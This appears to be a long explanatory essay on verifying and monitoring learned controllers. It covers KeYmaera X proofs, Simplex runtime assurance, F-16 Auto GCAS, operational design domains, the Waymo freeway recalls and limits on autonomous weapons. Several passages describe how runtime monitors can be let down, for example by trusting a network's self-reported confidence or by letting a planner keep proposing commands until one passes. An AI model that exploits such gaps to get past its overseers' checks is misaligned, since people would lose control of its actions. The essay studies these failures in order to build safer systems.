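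These formulas contain squares and products, but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight pieces, pass the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, and check every apparent counterexample against the exact curve.

Researchers tried the method on networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches in level flight. Each network handles one previous piece of advice, and they checked eight. They proved that the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of failure. In one failure, the pilot is already climbing as advised when the network reverses the advice, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

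### The highway study

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a challenge posed for a conference on formal methods. The challenge provided a written specification for a self-driving car on a highway and a simulator, highway-env, for training the controller. Their proof covers a single lane with one other car, either ahead or behind. When the other car is ahead, the invariant requires a gap large enough for the controlled car to stop without hitting it, even if the front car brakes as hard as any car can and the controlled car brakes only as hard as it is sure to manage. If both travel at 20 m/s and those braking rates are 6 and 3 m/s², the controlled car needs just over 33 m between the bumpers. As long as it starts with enough room and stays within the envelope, it never hits the other car, however long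 the trip.

They then trained a network with two layers of 256 units. In 1,000 simulated drives it had no crashes, as Prebet and colleagues report. The verifier ran for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions in which the network broke the rule. Starting the simulator from these regions produced 538 crashes, and braking would have prevented every one. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives. (A monitor that could override it brought this down to zero.)

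A second, smaller network trained with frequent emergency stops also had no crashes in 1,000 drives, this time with the front car braking. It also failed verification, with 11,059 regions. The study therefore proved that the envelope is free of collisions for unlimited time, but did not prove this for either network.

Prebet and colleagues traced much of the trouble to differences between the specification and the simulator:

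- In the specification, the "brake" command always slows a moving car. In the simulator's standard setting it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. They changed this setting before training their own networks.
- The specification allows the car ahead to brake hard at any time. The simulator moves other cars with a model that researchers built to study traffic jams, and in it they rarely brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn to expect it.
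- The specification describes continuous motion, while the simulator advances in small jumps. For the second network, 221 of the simulated crashes happened even when the car braked fully, which the theorem rules out. With smaller jumps those crashes disappeared.

The assumptions had been written down precisely enough to compare with the simulator, and this comparison revealed the mismatches, which had not shown up in a thousand drives without incident.

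### What a proof takes for granted

Concluding from a proof that a car is safe requires five assumptions: that the model of its motion is right, that the car knows its own state, that other road users behave as the model assumes, that the specification captures the harm that matters, and that the running software matches the model. KeYmaera X can't check whether any of these holds on a real road.

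Researchers now dispute how far such proofs can reach for AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell, Abate, Halpern and colleagues, proposes a way to give even highly autonomous systems "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". It combines a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a proof others can audit. The first three premises belong to the world model and the fourth to the specification, so a sceptic can accept every proof and still doubt the premises.

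No one has exact equations for a tyre on wet leaves, let alone for the effects of a general-purpose AI on the people who use it, so a proof about equations may not apply to the world. Defenders can answer that a model doesn't need to be exact if the possibilities it allows include what really happens. The highway model, for example, lets the braking force and the reaction time vary from moment to moment within limits. This is a good answer for cars, but wide limits require long gaps between them. If braking could be as weak as 1 m/s², as on ice, a car at 20 m/s would need 200 m of clear road. Engineers will prefer to assume stronger braking and keep the car off ice, and then someone has to check for ice. The objection still stands for an AI whose effects pass through people and markets, because it is unclear how anyone would set such limits for it.

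The controller can handle uncertainty about the car's own state in a similar way, up to a point. If the measured gap is wrong by at most 5 m, the controller can subtract 5 m before computing h. But a camera network can miss a dark lorry entirely, and nobody can state a maximum error for that. Abate and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees, which allows a stated probability of failure instead of certainty. This is a more honest claim, but the probability has to come from trials with real cameras, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those trials.

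Assumptions about other people are the easiest to break, because people can break them on purpose. The highway model covers more behaviour than a forecast of typical driving, since it allows the other car any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. It still assumes that the other car never reverses or changes lanes. A driver who cuts in 5 m ahead can make h negative at once, and after that no controller can guarantee safety. Some assumptions of this kind are necessary, because a car that had to be safe against any behaviour could not drive at all. Writing them down lets others test them against traffic records. This works for ordinary drivers, but much less well for an opponent, who will look for exactly the behaviour that the model leaves out. Bak and Tran accept that a faster aircraft flown with hostile intent can defeat any collision-avoidance system of this type.

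The specification can be too narrow even when everything else is right. A car that stops and never moves again satisfies d ≥ 0 forever. The highway theorems deal with one other car at a time, so they don't cover a car that brakes hard for the vehicle ahead and is struck by the one behind. The gap is wider for more general systems, because nobody can write "harm" as a formula, and a capable system that optimises within a partial formula may cause damage that the formula omits. A partial written specification still rules out the disasters listed in it, and people can inspect it before anyone uses the system, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody thought to list.

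The remaining premise is that the software matches the model, and small differences between them can reverse a result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time, and immrax refuted that claim. The three tools assumed that the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds, while immrax assumed that it responds continuously. This premise is unusual because much of it can be proved mathematically. A tool called VeriPhy generates monitoring code and a proof that the code's arithmetic is correct on the actual machine. Prebet and colleagues used a simpler Python version without that proof, which was reasonable for an experiment but wouldn't be for a car.

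AI systems now write machine-checked proofs at scale, so the mathematical part of this work takes people much less effort. In the highway study, people had to find the invariant and guide the prover through each theorem. An AI system can attempt both, and nobody has to trust it, because KeYmaera X rejects faulty proofs and took less than two minutes to check the longest one in the study. Engineers could then use more detailed models, with several lanes or cars on both sides. They will still have to brake real cars on wet roads to measure b for those conditions.

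## Monitoring in operation with a fallback controller

In the highway study, a monitor compared each command with the proved envelope as the car drove and overrode any that fell outside it. The monitor eliminated the first network's crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop, without any retraining of the network or further proof about its weights.

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and switching to a simpler, verified fallback controller when necessary. Zheng and colleagues recommend it for systems too complex to verify completely, because open surroundings and imperfect sensors will produce situations that nobody anticipated before release.

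### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade the control software of a running system. It consists of the unverified controller, a monitor, a switch and a fallback controller. Several times a second, they go through the same cycle:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
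2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to, and checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command on to the machine.
4. If it couldn't, the switch drops the command and passes on the fallback controller's command instead.

The safety argument is an induction, like the one for the control envelope. The fallback can keep the machine safe at the start, and every command that passes the check preserves this ability, so the fallback can always take over safely.

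For the car, engineers can work out the safe states in advance, and the monitor only has to check whether h ≥ 0 in the next state. For a more complicated machine, it may be impossible to compute that set. The monitor can then simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this simulation is usually manageable but depends on an accurate forecast, and forecasts tend to get less accurate the longer the manoeuvre takes. With this check in place, the fallback controller no longer needs a proof. If it suggests a manoeuvre that fails the check, the monitor rejects it and the machine follows the last one that passed.

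Since the argument rests on the monitor and the fallback, developers can retrain the network every week without repeating it. A proof about the network's weights would have to start again with each version. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this freedom is justified. They proved that over a trip of many decisions

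P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + η,

where each α limits the chance that the commands permitted at one step include a dangerous one, and η is the chance that the assumptions behind the fallback's proof fail. The network doesn't appear in the formula. Developers may replace it in the middle of a drive, even with one that someone designed to cause a crash, and the bound still holds. A poor network only makes the fallback intervene more often.

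The network must not be able to reach the brakes or engine without going through the monitor, and the monitor must not rely on anything the network reports about itself. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the network reports high confidence, which would let through a confident but wrong command. An error rate measured for single proposals also no longer holds if a planner can keep proposing commands until one passes.

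The risks also add up over repeated decisions. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000, so a monitor with a one-in-a-million chance of error at each decision guarantees only that the hourly risk stays below 3.6%. Commercial aviation aims for about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making the check deterministic and bounding the error in the estimated state once for the whole trip.

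### When the monitor has to act

The car is again travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Suppose half a second passes between the measurement that triggers the monitor and the brakes taking hold. The monitor's threshold must allow for the worst case, in which the learned controller accelerates at its full 2 m/s² for that half second. The car then covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.

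On a dry road it needs another 21²/(2 × 6) = 36.75 m to stop, so the monitor has to act when the gap is 47 m. If the sensor can overstate the gap by up to 2 m, the monitor has to act at a reading of 49 m. In general, the switching distance is

D = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) + e,

where τ is the delay, a the strongest acceleration that the learned controller can command, b the deceleration under full braking and e the largest error in the measured gap. The delay is expensive. A car that could brake instantly would need only 33.3 m, so half a second adds almost 14 m. The monitor also has to recalculate D as the speed changes, since at 10 m/s it is only about 15 m without range error.

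On a wet road, where b is 3 m/s², the car needs 73.5 m to stop from 21 m/s, and D without range error rises to 83.75 m. A monitor set for a dry road therefore can't guarantee that the car will stop in time. In the worst case, the monitor acts at 47 m, as designed, and the car still hits the obstacle at almost 15 m/s.

### Switching, filtering and warning

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command entirely with the fallback's. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the learned controller may steer into the same danger again, and the machine switches back and forth between the two. Passengers feel each switch, and the brakes wear. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until a further condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

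A safety filter changes the command as little as possible. At each step it computes the permitted command that is closest to the proposed one:

minimise |u − u_proposed|² over all commands u that satisfy the safety condition.

The safety condition usually comes from a barrier function such as h. To make the intervention gradual, designers can let h fall by at most a fraction of its current value at each step, such as a tenth. On the wet road at 20 m/s, with ten commands a second and no other delay, the filter permits full acceleration when the gap is above about 100 m and no acceleration at 87 m. At 77 m it requires braking at 1.5 m/s². A plain switch with the same reaction time could wait until about 70 m to override the learned controller and would then brake at the full 3 m/s². The filter intervenes more smoothly, but it begins to restrict the controller about 30 m earlier and needs more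 computing.

The Robotarium, a laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, uses a filter of this kind. People anywhere can submit code to drive its small robots around a real arena of about 3.7 by 4.3 m. Checking every program beforehand would be impractical, so the laboratory treats each one as a black box and filters its commands to keep the robots from colliding.

Raising an alarm is much weaker than either method, because someone still has to respond. Ground-collision warnings have saved many lives in aviation, but they don't work when a pilot is disoriented, distracted or unable to control the aircraft, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source collision-avoidance software. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over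 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft, all without effect. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

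The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, is a Simplex design in which the unverified controller is a human pilot. The monitor continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the fallback takes over with a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and climbing at 5 g. The pilot can interrupt it at any time.

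Its designers ranked "do no harm" as the first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. If the system can't confirm that its orientation sensors are right, it does nothing, because a wrong reading could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre.

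Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so. To determine when an intervention would be too early, the designers used a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground from many angles and speeds and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so a later intervention is not a nuisance. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations and on a manoeuvre that resembled what the pilots would have done themselves.

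In development tests that ended in 2010, the system carried out 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a working F-16 flies into the ground. Such crashes accounted for three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

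The system's rescues are well documented, but some descriptions overstate its record. The FAA VAIL Project states that F-16s have had no such accidents since the Air Force installed the system, and it counts loss of consciousness among the causes. This can't be true of the whole fleet. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in this way in November and December 2014, when installation had just begun. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* recounts that in April 2018 a pilot of the Thunderbirds display team passed out at the end of a five-second pull in a descending half-loop and died when the aircraft hit the ground. Whether the system was missing, switched off or too late on that flight, this was the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

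### Learned agents in a fighter

The US Air Force tests learned controllers in flight on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In one recent campaign, a learned agent from Lockheed Martin evaded a simulated missile. The agent practised in simulation before flying more than a hundred test points in the real aircraft, and Army Recognition reports that its behaviour carried over consistently. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that in 2026, agents using a live infrared sensor intercepted another aircraft 27 times over eight flights.

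Safety pilots sit on board and can disengage the agent. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, a company blog post, reports over 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026 in which no safety pilot had to do so. If this is right, it is encouraging, but 60 flights are too few to show much about rare failures. The arrangement reverses that of Auto GCAS, in which a simple program backs up a human pilot. A human is a capable fallback for an agent that is hard to predict, but nobody can verify a human's reactions as engineers verified Auto GCAS's single pull-up. An aircraft without a crew would also need a different fallback.

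### Checking the monitor

The whole argument now depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so these have to be simple enough to verify. ASTM F3269, ASTM International's standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, takes this approach. Its first edition followed the Simplex architecture and put the burden of verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the recovery functions. The second edition also allows filters. Hobbs and colleagues see the standard as a near-term route to certification, because the learned controller no longer has to satisfy rules that suit only hand-written software.

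Even simple monitors contain mistakes. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into C to run on the vehicle. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built in just under a year. For each monitor, it proves that the C code gives the same outputs as the original. Running it on Copilot's own test examples exposed several bugs in the compiler. For instance, the C code for the function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero, but Copilot defines the result as 0. Other bugs involved unsafe use of memory. Copilot's developers have fixed them all.

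Such a proof verifies the monitor but does not validate it. Even if the C code acts at 47 m exactly as specified, that distance is wrong for a wet road. A monitor also adds cost and parts that can fail, and it gives an attacker another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise omitting the monitor where a simple controller can do the job.

### Two states that look the same

The monitor has only the sensor readings to work with. Suppose the car is 84 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. The monitor should let the learned controller continue for another 37 m if the road is dry, but switch to the fallback immediately if it is wet. The readings may look almost the same in both cases.

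Wan and colleagues proved a limit on what any monitor can do here. Let α be the chance that it wrongly lets the car carry on when the road is wet, and β the chance that it needlessly intervenes when the road is dry. Let δ measure how far the readings from the two roads differ, from 0 if they follow exactly the same pattern to 1 if they always reveal which road it is. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof uses the fact that the monitor's decision depends only on the readings, so the chance that it permits "carry on" can differ between the two roads by at most δ. This chance is 1 − β on the dry road, so it is at least 1 − β − δ on the wet road.

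With δ = 0.1, a monitor can't be both reliable and useful. If it intervenes needlessly on only 5% of dry occasions, it must wrongly let the car continue on at least 85% of wet ones. If it wrongly lets the car continue on only 1% of wet occasions, it must intervene needlessly on at least 89% of dry ones. A better algorithm won't help, but a sensor that measures grip would, because it raises δ. Taking more readings helps only if each contains some information about whether the road is wet or dry.

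Safe driving is still possible under the theorem if the monitor permits only commands that are safe on both roads, which means treating every road as wet. If no such command exists, the monitor can hand control to the fallback, provided the fallback is safe on both. Otherwise, the designers have to ensure that one of the two states never arises, for example by keeping the car off wet roads.

The same problem is worse in perception. If the camera network misses a dark lorry, the monitor calculates a large gap and approves every command until the crash. A second learned network may not help much, because both may fail on the same image. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, on the principle that backups should use different algorithms or kinds of sensor so that they share fewer faults. This makes it more likely that one of them detects the lorry, though nobody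 can prove that one always will.

### When the fallback fails or does harm

Simplex needs a state in which the machine can remain safely. A car or a helicopter can usually stop, an ordinary aeroplane can circle until its fuel runs out, and a spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit. The monitor also has to keep the machine out of states from which it can't reach safety.

Escaping one danger may also lead an aircraft into another. If it climbs to avoid a hill, for example, it may enter airspace that a different monitor forbids. Engineers can give priority to the most urgent danger, which keeps each monitor simple but means that the aircraft sometimes breaks the less urgent rule. Alternatively, they can design one fallback that takes all the dangers into account, but this takes much more work.

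Auto GCAS can stay inactive when its sensors fail because there is a pilot on board who is usually conscious. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so it has to act even when it is unsure what has happened, often by pulling over and stopping.

A driverless taxi's fallback of pulling over injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit the woman and thrown her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to get out of the traffic. The car pulled over with the woman beneath it and dragged her about 6 m. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

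Pulling over is a sensible response to most faults, and a proof that the car could reach the kerb without hitting another vehicle would have held here. But the designers had left out a condition under which the car must not move at all. Auto GCAS has many such conditions, called interlocks, including one that blocks the pull-up while a fuel hose connects the aircraft to a tanker. Its engineers had to think of each one in advance, and an interlock for a person under the car works only if some sensor can detect the person. After the first impact, it would have been safest for the taxi to treat the woman's location as unknown.

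### Switching too early

A monitor can also be too cautious. If the car can't measure its grip and has to treat every road as wet, the fallback takes over at 83.75 m on dry roads too. Full braking then stops the car almost 37 m short of the obstacle, even after half a second of unwanted acceleration. The fallback therefore overrides even a learned controller that would have braked gently from 60 m.

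This is particularly damaging for controllers that adapt in service. Such a controller may be valuable because it can cope when a tyre loses pressure or part of a wing is damaged. If the monitor switches at the first unusual movement, control passes to a simple fallback whose designers assumed that everything was working, and the adaptive controller never gathers the data it needs to adjust. But nobody has examined a controller that is still adapting, so the monitor can't simply let unusual movements continue.

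*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes deciding when to switch controllers by whether recovery is still possible. The method scores each possible moment by how well the machine could recover from there, how much better that would be than leaving the current controller in charge, and how abrupt the handover would be. A moment qualifies only if the recovery path, with a margin for error around it, leads back to safety. Once the machine has lost this guarantee, later moments don't qualify, even if it drifts back within the margin. Auto GCAS uses a simpler version of this idea by waiting until the pull-up is almost too late. Waiting gives the main controller as much freedom as possible, but it leaves less room for error in the forecast.

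The monitor can also be less cautious if it has more than one fallback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a path-following robot has several verified fallback controllers. The monitor works out the region from which each one can recover under current conditions, which is generally larger than a region that has to hold under all conditions. If a faster fallback becomes usable during the recovery, the robot switches to it. The list of fallbacks is finite and in a fixed order, so the robot can't keep switching back and forth.

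For the braking car, this would mean acting at 47 m on dry roads and 83.75 m on wet ones, if it can distinguish them. Otherwise, it has to act at 83.75 m everywhere, unless something else keeps it off wet roads.

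## Limits on where and when a system may operate

The simplest way to keep the braking car off wet roads is to forbid them. Its developer declares that the car will drive only on dry roads, in daylight and at no more than 20 m/s, and then only has to show that it is safe in those conditions. These conditions are the car's operational design domain. J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the term as the operating conditions in which a system is designed to function. They can include weather, geography, time of day, road type and traffic.

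Declaring a car's operating limits doesn't enforce them. If it starts to rain halfway through a trip, something has to detect the rain and make the car respond.

### Lines, states and manners

An operational design domain can limit the conditions a car drives in as well as the places. People often confuse it with a geofence, which is a line on a map that the car may not cross. Most robotaxi domains include a geofence. A car can enforce one if it knows its position and has an up-to-date map, and an inspector can check compliance by plotting where the cars have been. But a geofence can't restrict a car to dry roads, because it still permits driving on a road inside the line when that road floods.

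A set of safe states, such as h ≥ 0 for the braking car, restricts speed and distance rather than place. A monitor can enforce it, and anyone with a theorem prover can check its safety proof. But the proof depends on the braking deceleration b, whose value comes from the operational design domain. An engineer can assume 6 m/s² only because the car is supposed to stay on dry roads.

Rules of conduct govern how the car treats other road users. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

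vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

where v_f is the speed of the car in front and b_f the hardest it might brake. The other symbols mean the same as in the monitor's switching distance, so the rule takes that distance, without the sensor error, and subtracts what the front car needs to stop. If both cars travel at 20 m/s on a wet road and the front car could somehow still brake at 6 m/s², the gap has to be 83.75 − 33.3, or about 50 m. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where the car can't see. Software can check a planned manoeuvre against them, and an investigator can check a recorded one.

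The formula's results depend on the numbers put into it. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model of this kind must include, such as how hard a car ahead might brake, but leaves others to choose the values.

A car can stay inside its geofence, keep h above zero and follow every RSS rule while driving somewhere it was never designed to operate. For example, it might keep a proper distance from everything around it while driving down a lane that a road crew has closed.

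### Leaving the domain unnoticed

Limiting where and when a car may drive greatly reduces the work of verifying it. A developer who excludes wet roads, snow and night driving doesn't have to prove or test anything about them. But the developer must also show that the car will detect when it has left the permitted conditions.

Suppose rain begins once every 50 hours of driving, and the car's rain detector misses it one time in 20. The car then drives on a wet road with its dry-road settings once every 1,000 hours. If one in a hundred of those episodes ends in a crash, the car crashes this way once every 100,000 hours. Ten million hours of flawless driving on dry roads wouldn't change that figure, because dry driving doesn't test whether the detector notices rain.

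Some limits are easy to monitor because the car has a clock and a speedometer and can receive weather forecasts. But nobody can list every condition that was missing from the training data, so researchers also build detectors for unfamiliar inputs. A detector scores how far each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are usually judged by the chance that they score a randomly chosen unfamiliar input higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%. In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, the better detectors for networks trained on a large collection of photographs reached about 95% when the unfamiliar images were very different, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 80% when the images showed objects resembling the known ones. The second figure matters more for driving, because the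 dangerous unfamiliar scene is usually an ordinary road with one thing wrong.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can score well in tests and still raise too many false alarms to be useful in a moving car. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. At ten images a second, the other 5% would produce a false alarm every two seconds. To raise only one false alarm in ten hours, the detector could wrongly flag only one image in 360,000, and a threshold set to achieve that would miss many more unfamiliar images. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than expected because consecutive images are nearly identical and tend to cause the same mistake.

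Yucen Lily Li, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025, that many detectors measure the wrong thing. These detectors reuse a network trained to label images, and measure how uncertain it is of the label or how unusual its internal signals are. Neither measures whether the image comes from outside the training data. If a new kind of object looks like a lorry, the network can label it as one with high confidence.

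### Having somewhere to stop

Once the car detects that it has left its domain, it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, normally a stop, that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The safest response depends on the place. Stopping at the kerb of a quiet street is fine, but stopping in the middle lane of a freeway risks a collision from behind. Pulling over can also be dangerous. Cruise's taxi injured a woman by moving to the roadside when it should have stayed where it was.

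A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. In May 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes how an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026). It couldn't yet rely on the cars to stop before entering the water, so it kept them away from places that might be flooded.

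### Waymo and the closed lanes

Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) recounts that the industry had long expected freeways to be easy, since they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across traffic. But Waymo drove on California's freeways for years before it began offering public rides there in November 2025.

In Phoenix, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and there were five more such events on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver.

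In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A better detector might fix the first fault, but the second can occur in a car that detects the cones and ranks another hazard as more dangerous. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't help with the second fault either, because traffic cones are familiar inputs.

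Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and let its remote staff help more when a car got into one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Some of the cars ran the fifth generation of Waymo's system and others ran the sixth. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened after the fix. In the same month, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried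 to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, amended Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways. The DMV's spokesman called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the cars had done so despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

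Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. For now the remedy is to stay off freeways. A second recall filed that day concerned cars that failed to obey police directing traffic by hand. KQED reports that the order also bars freeway testing, but Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

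Waymo points out that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and called them "largely isolated incidents" (quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It describes the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology, and it can cite a low overall rate of serious crashes. These points are fair but limited. The June filing doesn't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, and the rate may be low.

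But the regulator has the stronger argument. Even if one entry in five ended in a collision, eleven in a row without one would happen about 9% of the time, so the clean record is weak evidence. The entries were also clustered, with 15 of the 24 listed in the two recalls happening on three days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake, so if one car drives into a closure, the next is likely to do so too. And the entries continued after two rounds of fixes, which suggests that Waymo had not yet understood the problem.

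### Why nobody can draw a closed lane

A company can map a ban on freeways once and keep using that map, but a ban on closed lanes is harder to map because closures change. A company that gets the schedule of planned closures can add them to its map, as Waymo tried to do after Phoenix. However, crews start late, finish early and move the cones as the work moves. For the last few metres, the car has to see the cones, because they are the only reliable record of the boundary.

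A police traffic break is an even harder case. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass while others clear debris or deal with an accident. No map could contain this boundary, because it is a moving police car and lasts a few minutes. Hogan admits being confused the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the car, as most drivers would.

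These problems get worse at higher speeds. On a dry road, a car travelling at 25 mph can stop in about 10 m once the brakes take hold, but at 65 mph it needs about 70 m. A car on a freeway therefore has to recognise the cones from about seven times as far away, when they are only a few pixels tall in the camera image.

The DMV's order and Waymo's own pause both replace a boundary that the car has to perceive with one that a person can draw. This remedy is sound and probably the only one available at short notice, but it rules out every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have met no cones. The developer can resume those trips only by showing that the car's perception works.

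### Area, time and targets in war

Those who want to regulate autonomous weapons have proposed limits of the same kind. An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross set out its position in May 2021. It would prohibit weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and weapons that target human beings. It would restrict the rest in several ways:

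- The targets should be limited, for example to objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks.
- The duration, area and scale of use should be limited, so that a person can judge each specific attack.
- The weapons should operate only in certain situations, for example where there are no civilians.
- People should supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off.

Governments have negotiated such limits in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In the group's 2023 report, they agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The words "when necessary" leave much to each state's judgment. The group's 2025 drafts of a possible agreement kept the limits and mentioned self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms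 as one way to apply them. American policy, in Directive 3000.09, similarly requires designers to keep engagements within the time and area that commanders intend.

These limits look alike on paper but place very different demands on the machine, most obviously when an enemy jams its satellite positioning.

A time limit still works when a weapon is jammed, because enforcing it requires only a clock. The 1996 rules on landmines set a legal precedent. They allow at most one in ten remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An inspector can test a batch and count the failures. A limit on the number of attacks is just as easy to enforce, by counting them or by loading fewer warheads.

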